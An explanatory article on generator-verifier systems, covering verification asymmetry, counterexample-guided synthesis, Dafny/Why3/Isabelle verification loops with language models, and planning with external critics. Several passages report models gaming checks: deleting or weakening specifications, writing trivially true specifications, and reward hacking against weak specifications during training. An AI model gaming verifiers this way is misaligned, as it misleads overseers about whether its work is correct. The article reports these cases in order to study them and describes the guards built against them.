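# Generator-Verifier Systems: Getting Reliable Results from Unreliable AI Components

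## How a system can be more reliable than the model inside it

In a generator-verifier system, one software component proposes answers and another decides which to accept. The first, the generator, is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce new text, including computer code and mathematics, and that often makes mistakes. The second, the verifier, checks each proposal without assuming it is correct. Engineers build such systems to write programs, plan actions, prove theorems and run experiments. Since the system returns only answers that pass the check, their quality depends mainly on the verifier. The generator's error rate mostly affects how long the search takes and whether it produces an answer at all.

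### Four roles in a loop

Suppose a café manager asks a language model for next week's staff rota. Every shift needs two people, one of them must have a key, and nobody may close one evening and open the next morning. These rules are the specification, which states what a correct candidate must satisfy. The model receives the rules and the staff list and returns a complete rota. A short script, acting as the verifier, checks each shift. It finds that Ana closes on Tuesday and opens on Wednesday, so it rejects the rota and sends that clash back to the model to repair. When the candidate is a program, the equivalent of Ana's clash is a counterexample, an input on which the program violates its specification.

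Many rotas may satisfy the rules, and the manager wants a cheap one. An evaluator, here a few lines of code that add up the overtime bill, gives each valid rota a score instead of a yes or no. The fourth role is memory, which holds the clashes found so far and the cheapest valid rota. The system puts both into the model's next prompt. Without memory, the model may well propose Ana's double shift again on the fifth attempt. The loop stops when a valid rota is cheap enough or when it reaches the manager's limit on attempts.

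Real systems often leave a role out. Repeated sampling draws many independent candidates and keeps one that passes, so it needs no memory. Refinement asks the generator to revise a failed candidate using the verifier's feedback, so it needs a memory of at least the last failure. In every version, the script enforces only the rules that somebody wrote down. If Ana has booked Thursday off and nobody added that to the script, a rota with Ana on Thursday passes.

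### Why checking is often cheaper than finding

The loop is useful when checking a candidate takes much less work than finding a good one. In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, Wei calls this the asymmetry of verification and gives sudoku as an example.

Factoring shows a far wider gap between the work of finding an answer and the work of checking it. An RSA number is the product of two secret primes, and RSA encryption relies on such products being hard to factor. In 2020 a team factored RSA-250, which has 250 digits, after months of work on tens of thousands of computers. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number with the words "divides RSA-260" and almost nothing about the method. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* pointed out that anyone could confirm the result with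 one division. The magazine wrote that Lu had seemingly used no AI, but kjfriedo's Slovak-language report, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, credits graphics processors and AI agents. The disagreement doesn't affect the result, because the division leaves no remainder regardless of who or what found the factor.

Sixteen days later, an Anthropic researcher factored the 270-digit RSA-896 using the company's model Claude and idle graphics processors, according to Ivezic (2026) in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. The researcher, Weis (2026), printed both factors in *RSA-896*, and a reader can partly check them by hand. The factors end in 557919 and 513489, and the product of those endings ends in 269391, as RSA-896 does. A wrong pair could match these six digits by luck, but a computer can multiply the full factors in a fraction of a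 second and show whether they are correct.

Plans are also easier to check than to find. A plan is a sequence of actions, such as loading a parcel, driving to a depot and unloading. Each action requires certain facts to be true beforehand and changes certain facts afterwards. To check a plan, a program starts from the initial situation, confirms that the first action is possible, updates the situation, moves to the next action, and at the end compares the result with the goal. Checking a 20-step plan takes 20 such updates. If ten actions are available at each step, there are 10^20 sequences of that length. Good planning software avoids examining most of them, but unlike the checker, it still has to search.

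A checker can also confirm an answer that nobody could justify in advance. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) recalls George Pólya's half-serious advice to stare at a differential equation until a solution comes to mind. Substituting the guess into the equation shows whether it works, however it was found. The essay concludes that unreliable output from generative AI is likewise acceptable where verifying it is far easier than producing it.

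No one has proved that solving these problems must be harder than checking their solutions. Complexity theorists use P for the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP for the class whose solutions it can check quickly. *The P vs NP problem* explains that every problem in P is also in NP; whether the two classes are the same is an open question. The gap for factoring likewise reflects the best published methods, and a fast method may still exist.

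### HorizonMath: open problems with checkable answers

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) introduces HorizonMath, a benchmark built around this gap. It contains 113 problems from eight areas of mathematics and physics. Ten have known solutions and serve as calibration; the others were unsolved when the researchers assembled the set. Every problem asks for a definite object, such as a number, a formula or an arrangement of points, which a deterministic program can check even if nobody knows the answer beforehand.

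The programs check answers in three ways. For some problems, the target is a constant that mathematicians can compute to many digits but cannot write as a finite formula. The program evaluates the model's formula and compares the result with the reference value, normally to 20 digits. Other problems require an improvement on a published record. In one, the model must place 128 thin triangles of prescribed slopes so that they cover as little area as possible, and the program computes the area exactly. The remaining problems require an object that may not exist. One example is a set of three 10-by-10 Latin squares (grids in which each of ten symbols occurs once in every row and column) in which overlaying any two produces all 100 ordered pairs of symbols. The program can easily confirm a correct set, but it cannot show that none exists, however many attempts fail.

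The best model in the study, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort setting, solved 13 of the 113 problems, seven from the calibration set and six from the open ones. An older model, GPT-5.4 Pro, had found three of the same six. For the triangles it reduced the covered area from 0.1148, a record held by Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system, to 0.1091, about 5% less. Specialists confirmed all six results. Because runs were expensive, these scores come almost entirely from single attempts, so they measure the generators with hardly any benefit from repeated tries.

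### Where checking is not cheaper

HorizonMath leaves out written proofs because expert review and formal verification are hard to scale. The research group Epoch AI selected 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős for its own benchmark, and it describes their solutions as hard to verify. A specialist may need days to find the gap in a long argument that a language model can produce in minutes.

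Claims about all possible inputs can be hard to verify, even when it is easy to write a program that satisfies them. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it stops. This matters in practice when a program's author wants to deceive, because a flaw can be hidden behind one rare input, and the verifier must account for every input to rule flaws out. One solution is to require more from the generator, such as a proof that its program stops, and to reject any program that comes without one.

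Other checks are straightforward but slow. A model can suggest a drug in seconds, but testing it in a clinical trial takes years. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* argues against treating "hard to verify" as a single category, and one commenter on the essay expects tasks that are merely expensive to verify to be automated much sooner than the rest. That seems plausible, because enough money and time make an expensive check possible, but they can't supply a missing criterion for success.

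### The arithmetic of a perfect verifier

Let p be the probability that one draw from the generator is correct, and assume for now that the verifier makes no mistakes. One draw fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent draws all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of them is correct is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each draw is correct with probability p, the generator needs 1/p draws on average to produce its first correct answer. A generator that is right 2% of the time therefore needs 50. Each draw requires one generation and one check, so a resource-intensive check runs 50 times on average. With a limit of k = 100 draws, the chance that all of them fail is 0.98^100, or about 0.13, so the system finds a correct answer about 87% of the time. Raising that to 99% takes 228 draws. In the other 13% of runs with k = 100, the system returns nothing, which is usually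 a milder failure than returning a wrong answer.

The formula rests on three assumptions. First, p must be above zero on the particular problem being solved, which is easy to overlook because benchmarks report averages. Suppose a model succeeds 2% of the time across a set of problems because it has a 4% chance on half of them and no chance on the rest. A hundred draws per problem then solve about 49% of the set, not the 87% expected if every problem had a 2% chance, and further draws add almost nothing. Second, the draws must be independent. Refinement deliberately makes each attempt depend on earlier ones because feedback may raise the chance of success, but the model can also get stuck on variations of one bad idea. Third, the verifier must not err. This matters more as k grows, because the verifier has another chance to err with each additional wrong candidate.

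### Reliability by voting

An older way to get reliable results from unreliable parts is majority voting. *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956) proposed feeding the same information to several identical machines and taking the majority's result as true. If three machines each err with probability η, independently of one another, the majority is wrong when at least two of them are wrong, which has probability 3η² − 2η³. If each machine is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time.

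By the same formula, majority voting makes results worse when the components are usually wrong. If η = 0.98, meaning each machine is right 2% of the time, the majority is right only 0.12% of the time. Voting amplifies the components' existing tendency, so for a two-valued signal they must be right more often than wrong. With many possible answers, the most frequent one can be correct even when the components are right less than half the time, provided their errors are scattered. If a model gives one wrong answer more often than the correct one, voting will tend to select the wrong answer. A verifier instead checks each candidate against the specification, so one correct candidate among a hundred is enough.

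Von Neumann also allowed for errors in the device that takes the vote. If it fails with probability ε, the error of the result becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³). For ε below 1/6, repeated rounds of voting bring the error close to a stable level, about 10% when ε is 8%. At 1/6 or above, the error drifts towards 50%. In this simple design the machine can never be more reliable than its last component, which in a generator-verifier system is the verifier. To get around this limit, von Neumann replaced each wire with a large bundle and read the bundle's prevailing state. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes needed about 14,000-fold duplication to run eight hours between errors, even if its basic components failed only once in 200 operations. The calculation also assumed that errors were unrelated to earlier inputs or to each other, which von Neumann admitted was unrealistic. That assumption is no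 safer for copies of one language model, which share their training and hence many of their mistakes.

### What a passed check establishes

A verifier makes a false acceptance when it passes a candidate that violates the specification, and a false rejection when it refuses one that meets it. A sound verifier never makes a false acceptance, and a complete verifier never makes a false rejection. Neither property is enough alone, since a verifier that rejects every candidate is sound and one that accepts every candidate is complete. When a system cannot have both, designers usually give up some completeness, because a false rejection only means generating another candidate, while a false acceptance gives someone a wrong answer. Usage of the two terms varies. TPTP's *Trusting the Verifier*, from automated theorem proving, swaps them, calling a verifier complete if it finds every fault and sound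 if it finds only faults.

Checks also differ in what a pass means, and HorizonMath happens to contain an example of each main kind.

| Kind of check | What a pass establishes | Example in HorizonMath |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The statement holds in every case it covers, given the axioms and valid steps | A derivation of a formula for an integral |
| Rule check | This particular object has every property on the list | Three Latin squares and their pairs |
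| Test | The candidate gave the right result on the cases tried | Agreement with a reference value to 20 digits |
| Measurement | The candidate reached this score under these conditions | The area that 128 triangles cover |
| Model's opinion | Another model judged the candidate acceptable | A screen for forbidden operations |

The integral shows how two of these differ. It comes from a calculation in physics, has the value 1.77425..., and had no known closed formula. GPT-5.4 Pro proposed one built from the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions, and its value matches the integral's to 140 digits. That is overwhelming evidence, but two different numbers can agree to any finite number of digits, and Wang and colleagues class formulas that pass the numerical comparison as strong conjectures until someone proves them. The paper also proves this formula by deriving it from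 the integral through a chain of known identities.

A language model does the screening in the last row. The specification requires a finite formula, and a program that computes the integral numerically would produce the right digits without giving one. Wang and colleagues concede that their screen may miss a subtle loophole or reject an unusual but legitimate answer, but it would be hard to do without. GPT-5.4 Pro solved eight problems under the full procedure, and the screen flagged another 43 of its answers for forbidden operations after they had passed the numerical check.

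## Program synthesis from counterexamples

Program synthesis automatically constructs a program from a description of what it should do. Researchers had a generator-verifier loop for this long before language models could write code. In 2006, *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues) introduced Sketch, a programming language in which the programmer leaves out the hard parts and a synthesizer fills them in.

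A Sketch user writes a simple specification, which may be slow, and a sketch, which is a fast program with holes, marked `??`, where the details are hard to get right. The synthesizer looks for constants to put in the holes so that both programs return the same output on every input. One example marks the position of the rightmost 0 in a binary word with a 1 and sets every other bit to 0, so 10100111 becomes 00001000. The specification goes through the bits one at a time. The sketch is a single line, `~(x + ??) & (x + ??)`, in which `~` flips every bit and `&` keeps a 1 only where both words have one. The synthesizer puts 0 in the first hole and 1 in the second.

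Even for 8-bit words, these two holes allow 65,536 fillings, and trying each one on all 256 inputs would take almost 17 million comparisons. With 32-bit words there are 2^64 fillings. The difficulty lies in the combination of "some filling" and "every input". If h stands for the hole values, x for the input and φ for the specification, the task is to find an h for which

∀x φ(h, x).

The loop splits the search for a correct program h into two easier searches. The generator looks for an h that works on a short list of stored inputs. The verifier then searches all inputs for an x that makes φ(h, x) false. If it finds one, the loop adds this counterexample to the list and the generator searches again. If none exists, h is correct. The method is now called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), where "inductive" means generalising from examples.

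With this method, Sketch produced the most complex part of an efficient implementation of AES, the standard cipher, in about an hour. The method guarantees correctness only for finite programs, which have a fixed maximum input size and always stop after a bounded number of operations. Solar-Lezama and colleagues also sketched Karatsuba's fast multiplication algorithm for integers of a small fixed size. The algorithm works for integers of any size, but the check proves the program correct only for the chosen size.

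### What a solver does

Sketch uses a SAT solver for each half of the loop. A SAT solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver does the same for formulas that also contain integers, arithmetic or arrays. To check a program, the verifier gives the solver the negation of the specification. Any values that satisfy the negation are a counterexample. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the program is correct for all inputs. On a hard formula, the solver may run out of time and return neither answer.

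### A run by hand: the larger of two numbers

*Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (Alur, 2014) illustrates the loop with a function f(x, y) that should return the larger of two integers. The specification requires f(x, y) to be at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them. Suppose the generator can use x, y, addition and conditionals of the form "if x ≤ y then ... else ...". The generator goes through candidates from shortest to longest and skips any that give a wrong answer on a stored input.

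The list of stored inputs starts empty, so the first candidate, x, goes straight to the solver. The solver returns the counterexample (0, 1), where x gives 0 instead of 1. The next candidate, y, gives 1 on that input, so it also goes to the solver, which returns (1, 0). The generator now skips x + x, which fails on (0, 1), and proposes x + y, which gives 1 on both stored inputs. The solver returns (1, 1), where x + y gives 2 instead of 1. After skipping a few more candidates, the generator reaches "if x ≤ y then y else x". This fits all three inputs, and the solver, on its fourth run, establishes that no integers violate the specification.

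The right answer on each of the three stored inputs is 1, so any other value eliminates the candidate.

| Candidate | Output on (0, 1) | Output on (1, 0) | Output on (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| y | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| x + x | **0** | **2** | **2** |
| x + y | 1 | 1 | **2** |
| if x ≤ y then x else y | **0** | **0** | 1 |
| if x ≤ y then y else x | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The stored inputs eliminate many programs before they reach the verifier. Any sum of x's and y's has the form ax + by. Fitting (0, 1) requires b = 1, and fitting (1, 0) requires a = 1, but the sum then gives 2 on (1, 1). These three inputs therefore rule out every such sum, however long. Alur's version also allows the constants 0 and 1. The constant 1 fits all three inputs in the table, so eliminating it takes another counterexample, (0, 0).

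A program can fit all the stored inputs and still be incorrect. For example, "if x ≤ y then y else x + y" also gives 1 on all three, but returns 3 for (2, 1). The generator happened to reach the correct conditional first because the correct conditional is shorter.

### Why the loop ends

The generator never proposes a rejected program again, because the loop stores the input on which that program failed and the generator proposes only programs that handle every stored input correctly. With N possible candidates, the verifier therefore runs at most N times before the loop finds a correct program or establishes that no candidate is correct. For the 8-bit sketch above, the limit is 65,536 runs, but Solar-Lezama and colleagues found that real problems needed only a few, because each counterexample removes many candidates.

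The argument fails if programs can be any length. A generator could then respond to every counterexample by adding a line to a list: if the input is (0, 1), return 1; if it is (1, 0), return 1; and so on. Each list fits all the stored inputs but is wrong on some new one, so the loop can run forever.

*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) places CEGIS in a wider family of methods in which a learner sends queries to an oracle. The learner might request a correct example, a label for an example it chooses, or a counterexample to its current program. It can also request a second program that fits the examples so far, along with an input on which the two programs differ. This query helps when checking a program against the full specification takes a lot of computation, as when analysts untangle deliberately obscured malware. The paper also distinguishes oracles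 that can prove a program correct from those that only search for counterexamples and may miss an error.

Jha and Seshia asked whether better counterexamples would let a loop learn more programs when the set of candidates is infinite. Always returning the smallest counterexample doesn't change what the loop can eventually learn, although it might still affect the speed. They also considered returning only counterexamples smaller than some correct example already seen, which resembles simulating a system for no longer than its known good runs. This restriction reduces what a learner with unlimited memory can learn. If memory is limited, it makes some classes of programs learnable that otherwise would not be, but makes others unlearnable.

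For finite sets of programs, they prove that the teaching dimension is a lower limit on the number of counterexamples. The teaching dimension is the number of examples a teacher needs to single out any program in the set. Among the four programs that reached the verifier in the run above, one example can never single out the correct one, because the larger number is always either x or y and that candidate fits too. Two examples are enough, because (1, 2) eliminates x and x + y, and (2, 1) eliminates y. The run used three because the solver returned less informative inputs. A designer can therefore save iterations by choosing which valid counterexample the verifier returns.

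### When a language model replaces the solver

A language model can write a whole program without a sketch, including loops and data structures that would make the solver's search enormous. But it receives the stored counterexamples as text in a prompt, and nothing forces its next program to fit them. It may fix the latest failure and reintroduce an earlier one, or return the rejected program with only the variable names changed.

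The loop should therefore run each new candidate on all the stored inputs before it calls the verifier. Running a short program on twenty inputs usually takes far less compute than attempting a proof. If the candidate fails a stored input, the loop can send that input straight back to the model.

Replaying stored inputs saves work for the verifier, but the model could still submit refuted programs indefinitely. Even a finite set of candidates therefore no longer guarantees that the loop ends, so it needs a limit on attempts. When a solver finds no filling that fits the stored inputs, the programmer learns that the sketch cannot work, but repeated failures by a language model don't show this. The verifier still provides the same assurance about the programs it accepts.

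Many current systems use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that relies on an SMT solver. A Dafny programmer states what a piece of code may assume about its input and what it must guarantee about its output. For loops, Dafny usually also needs an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. For example, if a loop adds the numbers from 1 to n, i is the last number added and s is the running total, then the invariant is s = i(i + 1)/2. When the loop stops at i = n, the total must be n(n + 1)/2. Without the invariant, Dafny may reject a correct program. A rejection can therefore mean that the code is wrong or only that its proof is incomplete, and in the second case there may be no failing input to store.

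### AxDafny: checks and rolling notes

*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) adapts an agent that writes Lean proofs to write verified Dafny programs. A language model, the proposer, returns a complete file with code, invariants and other proof hints. A script then checks that the file keeps all the original assumptions and guarantees, since the proposer could otherwise pass by deleting a hard guarantee. The script also rejects commands that tell Dafny to accept a claim without proof. Next, Dafny runs, and its error messages go back to the proposer with line numbers. A second language model looks for tricks the script misses, such as redefining a condition so that it is always true.

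The proposer receives its previous attempt in full, along with the reasoning behind it and the resulting feedback. It also receives a page of notes on all earlier attempts, which a separate model call rewrites each time to add the newest lesson. The notes are shorter than a full history, but they can omit a detail that a stored counterexample would preserve exactly.

Breen and colleagues allowed up to 20 attempts per task. On DafnyBench, which has 782 programs with the proof hints missing, AxDafny with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro verified 92.7%, compared with 68.5% for a single attempt by the same model. Their new benchmark of 250 programming-competition problems is harder because the model must write the program as well as the proof. AxDafny verified 56.4% of these, compared with 11.6% for a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AxDafny's success rate fell from 75% on the easy problems to 28%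 on the hard ones. Both comparisons set many attempts against one, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from feedback and how much from extra tries.

The researchers then translated the verified easy and medium solutions into Python and ran them on the competition's tests. Of 127 programs, 38 passed. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. The specifications mostly described correct output and set no limit on running time, so a slow program that was easy to prove correct could pass verification. The translation to Python also slowed some programs.

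### TrustedCode: ten repairs

*TrustedCode* (Danial and Khan, 2026) starts from existing Python code. Claude Sonnet 4 adds type annotations, then translates the program into WhyML (the language of the Why3 verification platform) and writes the specification. An automatic prover checks the result. If the check fails, the model receives the error log and all earlier versions, and it has ten tries to produce a version that passes.

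The test used ten small programs. Those with only simple branching took 1.5 tries on average, those with for-loops took 4, and those with while-loops took 5.5. Bubble sort still had no proof after ten tries. More complex programs did not always take more tries. Summing an array took all ten, while binary search, which looks harder, took eight.

About half of the errors came from gaps in the model's knowledge, mostly of Why3's libraries, and roughly 30% from faulty syntax. In the greatest common divisor program, the model used the wrong symbol for remainder, replaced it with an incorrect library reference, and then repeated that mistake before finding a solution. Danial and Khan conclude that Why3's error messages are poorly suited to this kind of repair. They also saw the model fall back on simpler specifications when it could not prove complex ones. This makes passing verification easier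 but less informative, which is why AxDafny checks that the original guarantees remain.

### Three verifiers for one program

A program can pass one formal verification tool and fail another because the tools check different properties. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built FORGE, a system in which Claude Opus 4.8 writes Java controllers for robots and a chain of programs converts the Java into input for three verifiers. Dafny checks the guarantees required of each transition between modes. FDR4 treats the controller as a set of communicating processes and checks for deadlocks, where no event can happen, and for endless internal cycles. Isabelle, a proof assistant, checks general properties of the controller's states.

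| Defect | Dafny | FDR4 | Isabelle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A transition breaks its guarantee | catches | misses | misses |
| A mode accepts no event | misses | catches | misses |
| Internal steps repeat forever | misses | catches | misses |
| No operation covers a possible state | misses | misses | catches |
| An update breaks a state invariant | misses | misses | catches |
| The specification is trivially true | misses | misses | misses |

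A controller for a chemical-detecting robot had a final mode with no code. Dafny accepted the controller because that mode had no transition to check, and FDR4 accepted it too. Isabelle's proof stopped at the final state because no operation applied to it. The model added an idle step, as directed in the error report, and the next proof succeeded. FORGE uses a separate audit for the defect in the last row. Wei and colleagues added it after an early version generated specifications that amounted to "true", which every verifier passed.

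They tested the system on three controllers of roughly 220 to 620 lines. None of 30 single attempts passed all the checks. With feedback from the verifiers, all 15 runs passed within two or three iterations. In another 15 runs, the researchers returned only compilation and conversion errors and withheld the verifiers' results. Every final program failed at least one verifier. Withholding the results also changed when a run stopped, so this experiment doesn't cleanly isolate the value of feedback, but it shows that code can compile and convert without errors and still be far from correct.

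Only Dafny caught the failure in six of those final programs, and only Isabelle caught it in two. FDR4 was never the only tool to reject a program, so its distinct contribution in the table did not change these verdicts. All three tools check models extracted from the Java, and nobody has proved that the extraction preserves the program's meaning. The programs that extract the models are therefore part of the trusted base, the parts that must be correct for an accepted result to be correct.

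### Verifier feedback for training and search

A verifier's verdicts can also be used to train the generator. In the MIT thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) used reinforcement learning to train openly available models, rewarding Dafny programs that passed verification. The verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but part of that rise came from models exploiting weak specifications without solving the intended problems. Tan removed vulnerable tasks and trained again, letting the model revise its programs after verifier feedback. On the cleaner benchmark, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. A loophole does more harm in training than in a single search, because rewarding the model for exploiting it makes the model more likely to do so again.

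Tan's other approach left the model unchanged and used the feedback to organise the search. The system works in Lean, a language in which a machine can check both programs and proofs. It breaks a task into smaller goals, works on them separately and repairs the parts that fail. On a pilot set, its pass rate was 69.2%, compared with 46.2% for direct repair. On a larger benchmark, it solved 7 of 42 tasks that had remained unsolved. Results were still weak on tasks from a real cryptography library, where a proof depends on code spread across a whole project.

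### How many iterations to expect

Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, offer a formula for budgeting attempts. They divide the work into four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding the loop invariants and completing the proof with an SMT solver. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and the model repeats the stage until it succeeds, then moves on to the next.

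One stage takes 1/δ attempts on average, just as repeated sampling takes 1/p draws, so all four stages take 4/δ, or 8 when δ = 0.5. If the stages differ in difficulty, δ can stand for the lowest of their success chances, and 4/δ is then an upper limit on the average. Individual runs can take longer. At δ = 0.5, 1% of simulated runs took more than about 17 attempts.

The paper reports 90,000 trials that agree closely with the formula. The trials add up random numbers drawn from the distribution that the formula assumes, without running a language model, so they confirm the arithmetic but do not test the assumptions. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge this and leave tests on real systems to future work.

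The main assumption is that δ stays the same on every attempt, regardless of earlier failures. AxDafny's results on DafnyBench don't fit this assumption well. Gemini succeeded on 68.5% of tasks in a single attempt. If every attempt at every task had that chance of success, two or three of the 782 tasks (about 0.3%) would remain unsolved after five attempts, and practically none after 20. In fact 57 remained, and most of the gains came in the first five iterations. Perhaps those tasks were much harder from the start, or perhaps the model kept repeating its errors, as it did in TrustedCode. We can't tell which from the totals, but in both cases a failure is evidence that the next attempt is less likely to succeed than the average suggests.

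Benchmark averages can mislead here, as they can with repeated sampling. If δ is 0.9 for half of the tasks and 0.1 for the rest, the formula gives 8 attempts for the average δ of 0.5, but the tasks need about 22 attempts on average. Dantas and colleagues collect values of δ between 0.36 and 0.88 from the literature, but these are success rates over whole benchmarks, so they could mislead in the same way.

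The formula also assumes that a program never falls back to an earlier stage. In FORGE's 15 successful runs, no repair broke a check that had already passed. But AxDafny's proposer returns a whole new file each time, which can fail to compile. If every rewrite has to pass all four stages, each with probability 0.5, its chance of success is 0.5^4, or 1 in 16, and the loop needs 16 rewrites on average.

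Dantas and colleagues suggest measuring the success rate during a run and clearing the model's context when that rate drops below 0.3. Clearing the context can stop the model from repeating a bad idea from its earlier attempts. The loop should keep the stored counterexamples so that it can still reject old mistakes without calling the verifier again.

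## Planning with outside critics and with self-criticism

A plan checker gets each action's requirements (preconditions) and effects from a domain model, which classical planners also use to search for plans. Planning is therefore a convenient task for comparing a language model working alone with one that has an outside verifier and one that checks its own answers.

In 2023, language models working alone planned badly. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 600 problems from Blocksworld, a toy world in which a hand moves one block at a time to build given stacks. GPT-4 solved 34% of the problems, which had three to five blocks each. Of 50 people given one problem each, 39 solved theirs. When the researchers gave the actions and properties misleading names, such as "attack" for "pick up", GPT-4's success rate fell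 to 4%. Renaming does not affect a classical planner, which uses only a problem's logical structure.

### LLM-Modulo

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models can't plan reliably or verify plans, but are good at suggesting them. The name "LLM-Modulo" comes from satisfiability modulo theories, the technique behind Dafny's solver.

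In LLM-Modulo, the language model guesses plans and translates each one into the format that a critic needs. It also helps a domain expert draft the domain model once per domain, and helps the user fill in missing details of the request once per problem. Neither person takes part in the guessing and checking that follows. Prompting the model repeatedly would take too much of their time, and a person who keeps pointing out flaws until the plan works may have supplied the solution instead of the model.

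Hard critics check correctness, including preconditions, timing and resources. Soft critics judge matters such as style and the user's preferences. A language model may act only as a soft critic. The system accepts a plan only when every hard critic does, so its soundness comes from the hard critics, while its completeness depends on whether the language model ever proposes a suitable plan. The critics enforce only what somebody wrote down, so if the domain model omits fuel, they can accept a delivery plan in which a truck runs out of it.

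Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a classical planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient on problems it can handle. They intend the loop for requests that do not fit a planner's input language, such as a holiday with varied sights within a budget. Even there, good critics can reject bad plans but cannot make a weak generator produce good ones. On one travel-planning benchmark, the best prompting methods with GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded 0.7% of the time. Adding critics and up to ten rounds of feedback raised the success rate about sixfold, to only about 4%.

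### One plan through the loop

Valmeekam and colleagues had already run a simple version of this loop with VAL, a plan checker that reports any unmet precondition or goal. In one problem, the blocks start in a single stack of yellow, red, orange and blue, from top to bottom. The goal is to put yellow on blue and red on yellow.

GPT-4's first plan began by lifting the red block, although the yellow one was still on top of it. The next prompt gave VAL's finding in plain English. It called the plan invalid, named the action at step 1, "unstack the red block from on top of the orange block", and gave the unmet precondition, "the red block is clear". GPT-4 apologised and wrote a new plan. VAL rejected the first seven:

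| Plan | Failing action | What VAL found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Step 1: lift red off orange | Red is not clear |
| 2 | Step 7: pick up red | Red is not clear |
| 3 | Step 7: lift red off orange | Red is not clear and is not on orange |
| 4 | Step 9: pick up yellow | Yellow is not clear |
| 5 | Step 9: pick up yellow | Yellow is not clear |
| 6 | Step 9: pick up yellow | Yellow is not clear |
| 7 | None | Neither goal is met |

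The fourth plan took the stack apart, put red on yellow, and then tried to move yellow onto blue. Reversing the last two moves would have solved the problem. VAL's message identified the blocked step but not the ordering mistake behind it, and the sixth plan repeated the fourth plan's first nine steps.

The researchers ran the loop for up to 15 rounds on 50 problems from each domain, all of which GPT-4 had failed at its first attempt. GPT-4 solved 41 of the Blocksworld problems (82%), after an average of 3.7 rounds of feedback. It solved 35 in Logistics, where trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages, but only 5 in the renamed Blocksworld. Kambhampati and colleagues cite the 82% without mentioning that GPT-4 had already failed all 50 problems once. If those 50 were typical of its Blocksworld failures, GPT-4 with VAL would solve about 88% of all the Blocksworld problems.

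In one renamed problem, after several rejections, GPT-4 answered that the goal was impossible, although a four-step plan existed. It repeated this answer until the rounds ran out, and VAL rejected it each time because the goal remained unmet.

### GPT-4 as its own critic

These runs gave GPT-4 extra attempts as well as explanations, so they don't show which of the two helped. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) separated the two effects in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, and also tested GPT-4 as the verifier. They used 100 problems from each of four domains: Blocksworld, its renamed version, Game of 24 and graph colouring. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network with a limited number of colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour.

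For self-criticism, one call to GPT-4 proposed an answer and a separate call judged it. If the critic rejected the answer, the system added the critique to the prompt and GPT-4 tried again, until the critic accepted an answer or 15 rounds had passed. The researchers then replaced the critic with a sound verifier: an arithmetic library for Game of 24, a short script for colouring, and VAL for plans. They varied how much feedback GPT-4 received from the verifier. In the last set of runs it received none, and the system resent the original prompt until an answer passed.

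| Arrangement (% solved) | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Renamed Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One guess | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 as critic | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Sound verifier, pass or fail only | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Sound verifier, first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Sound verifier, all errors | not run | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Up to 15 fresh guesses, sound verifier | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
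| Up to 25 fresh guesses, sound verifier | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
| Most common of 15 guesses, no verifier | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

Self-criticism helped in Blocksworld and lowered the score in the other three domains. A sound verifier raised the score in all four.

### Why self-criticism lowered the scores

The main problem in colouring and renamed Blocksworld was false rejection. Stechly and colleagues measured GPT-4's errors as a critic on a separate set of correct and incorrect answers:

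| Domain | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 20.7% | 10.4% |
| Graph colouring | 95.8% | 6.5% |
| Blocksworld | 15.5% | 18.6% |
| Renamed Blocksworld | 97.1% | 0.5% |

The critic's overall accuracy hides this. On colouring, the critic was right 72% of the time, but 382 of the 500 test colourings were wrong, so a critic that rejected every colouring would have been right 76% of the time.

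When the critic rejects a correct answer, GPT-4 has to replace it, and the replacement may be wrong. But false rejections explain only part of the drop. If every new colouring had the same 16% chance of being correct as the first, the loop would score about 13% after 15 rounds, given the error rates in the table. It scored 2%, which suggests that GPT-4's later guesses were worse than its first ones.

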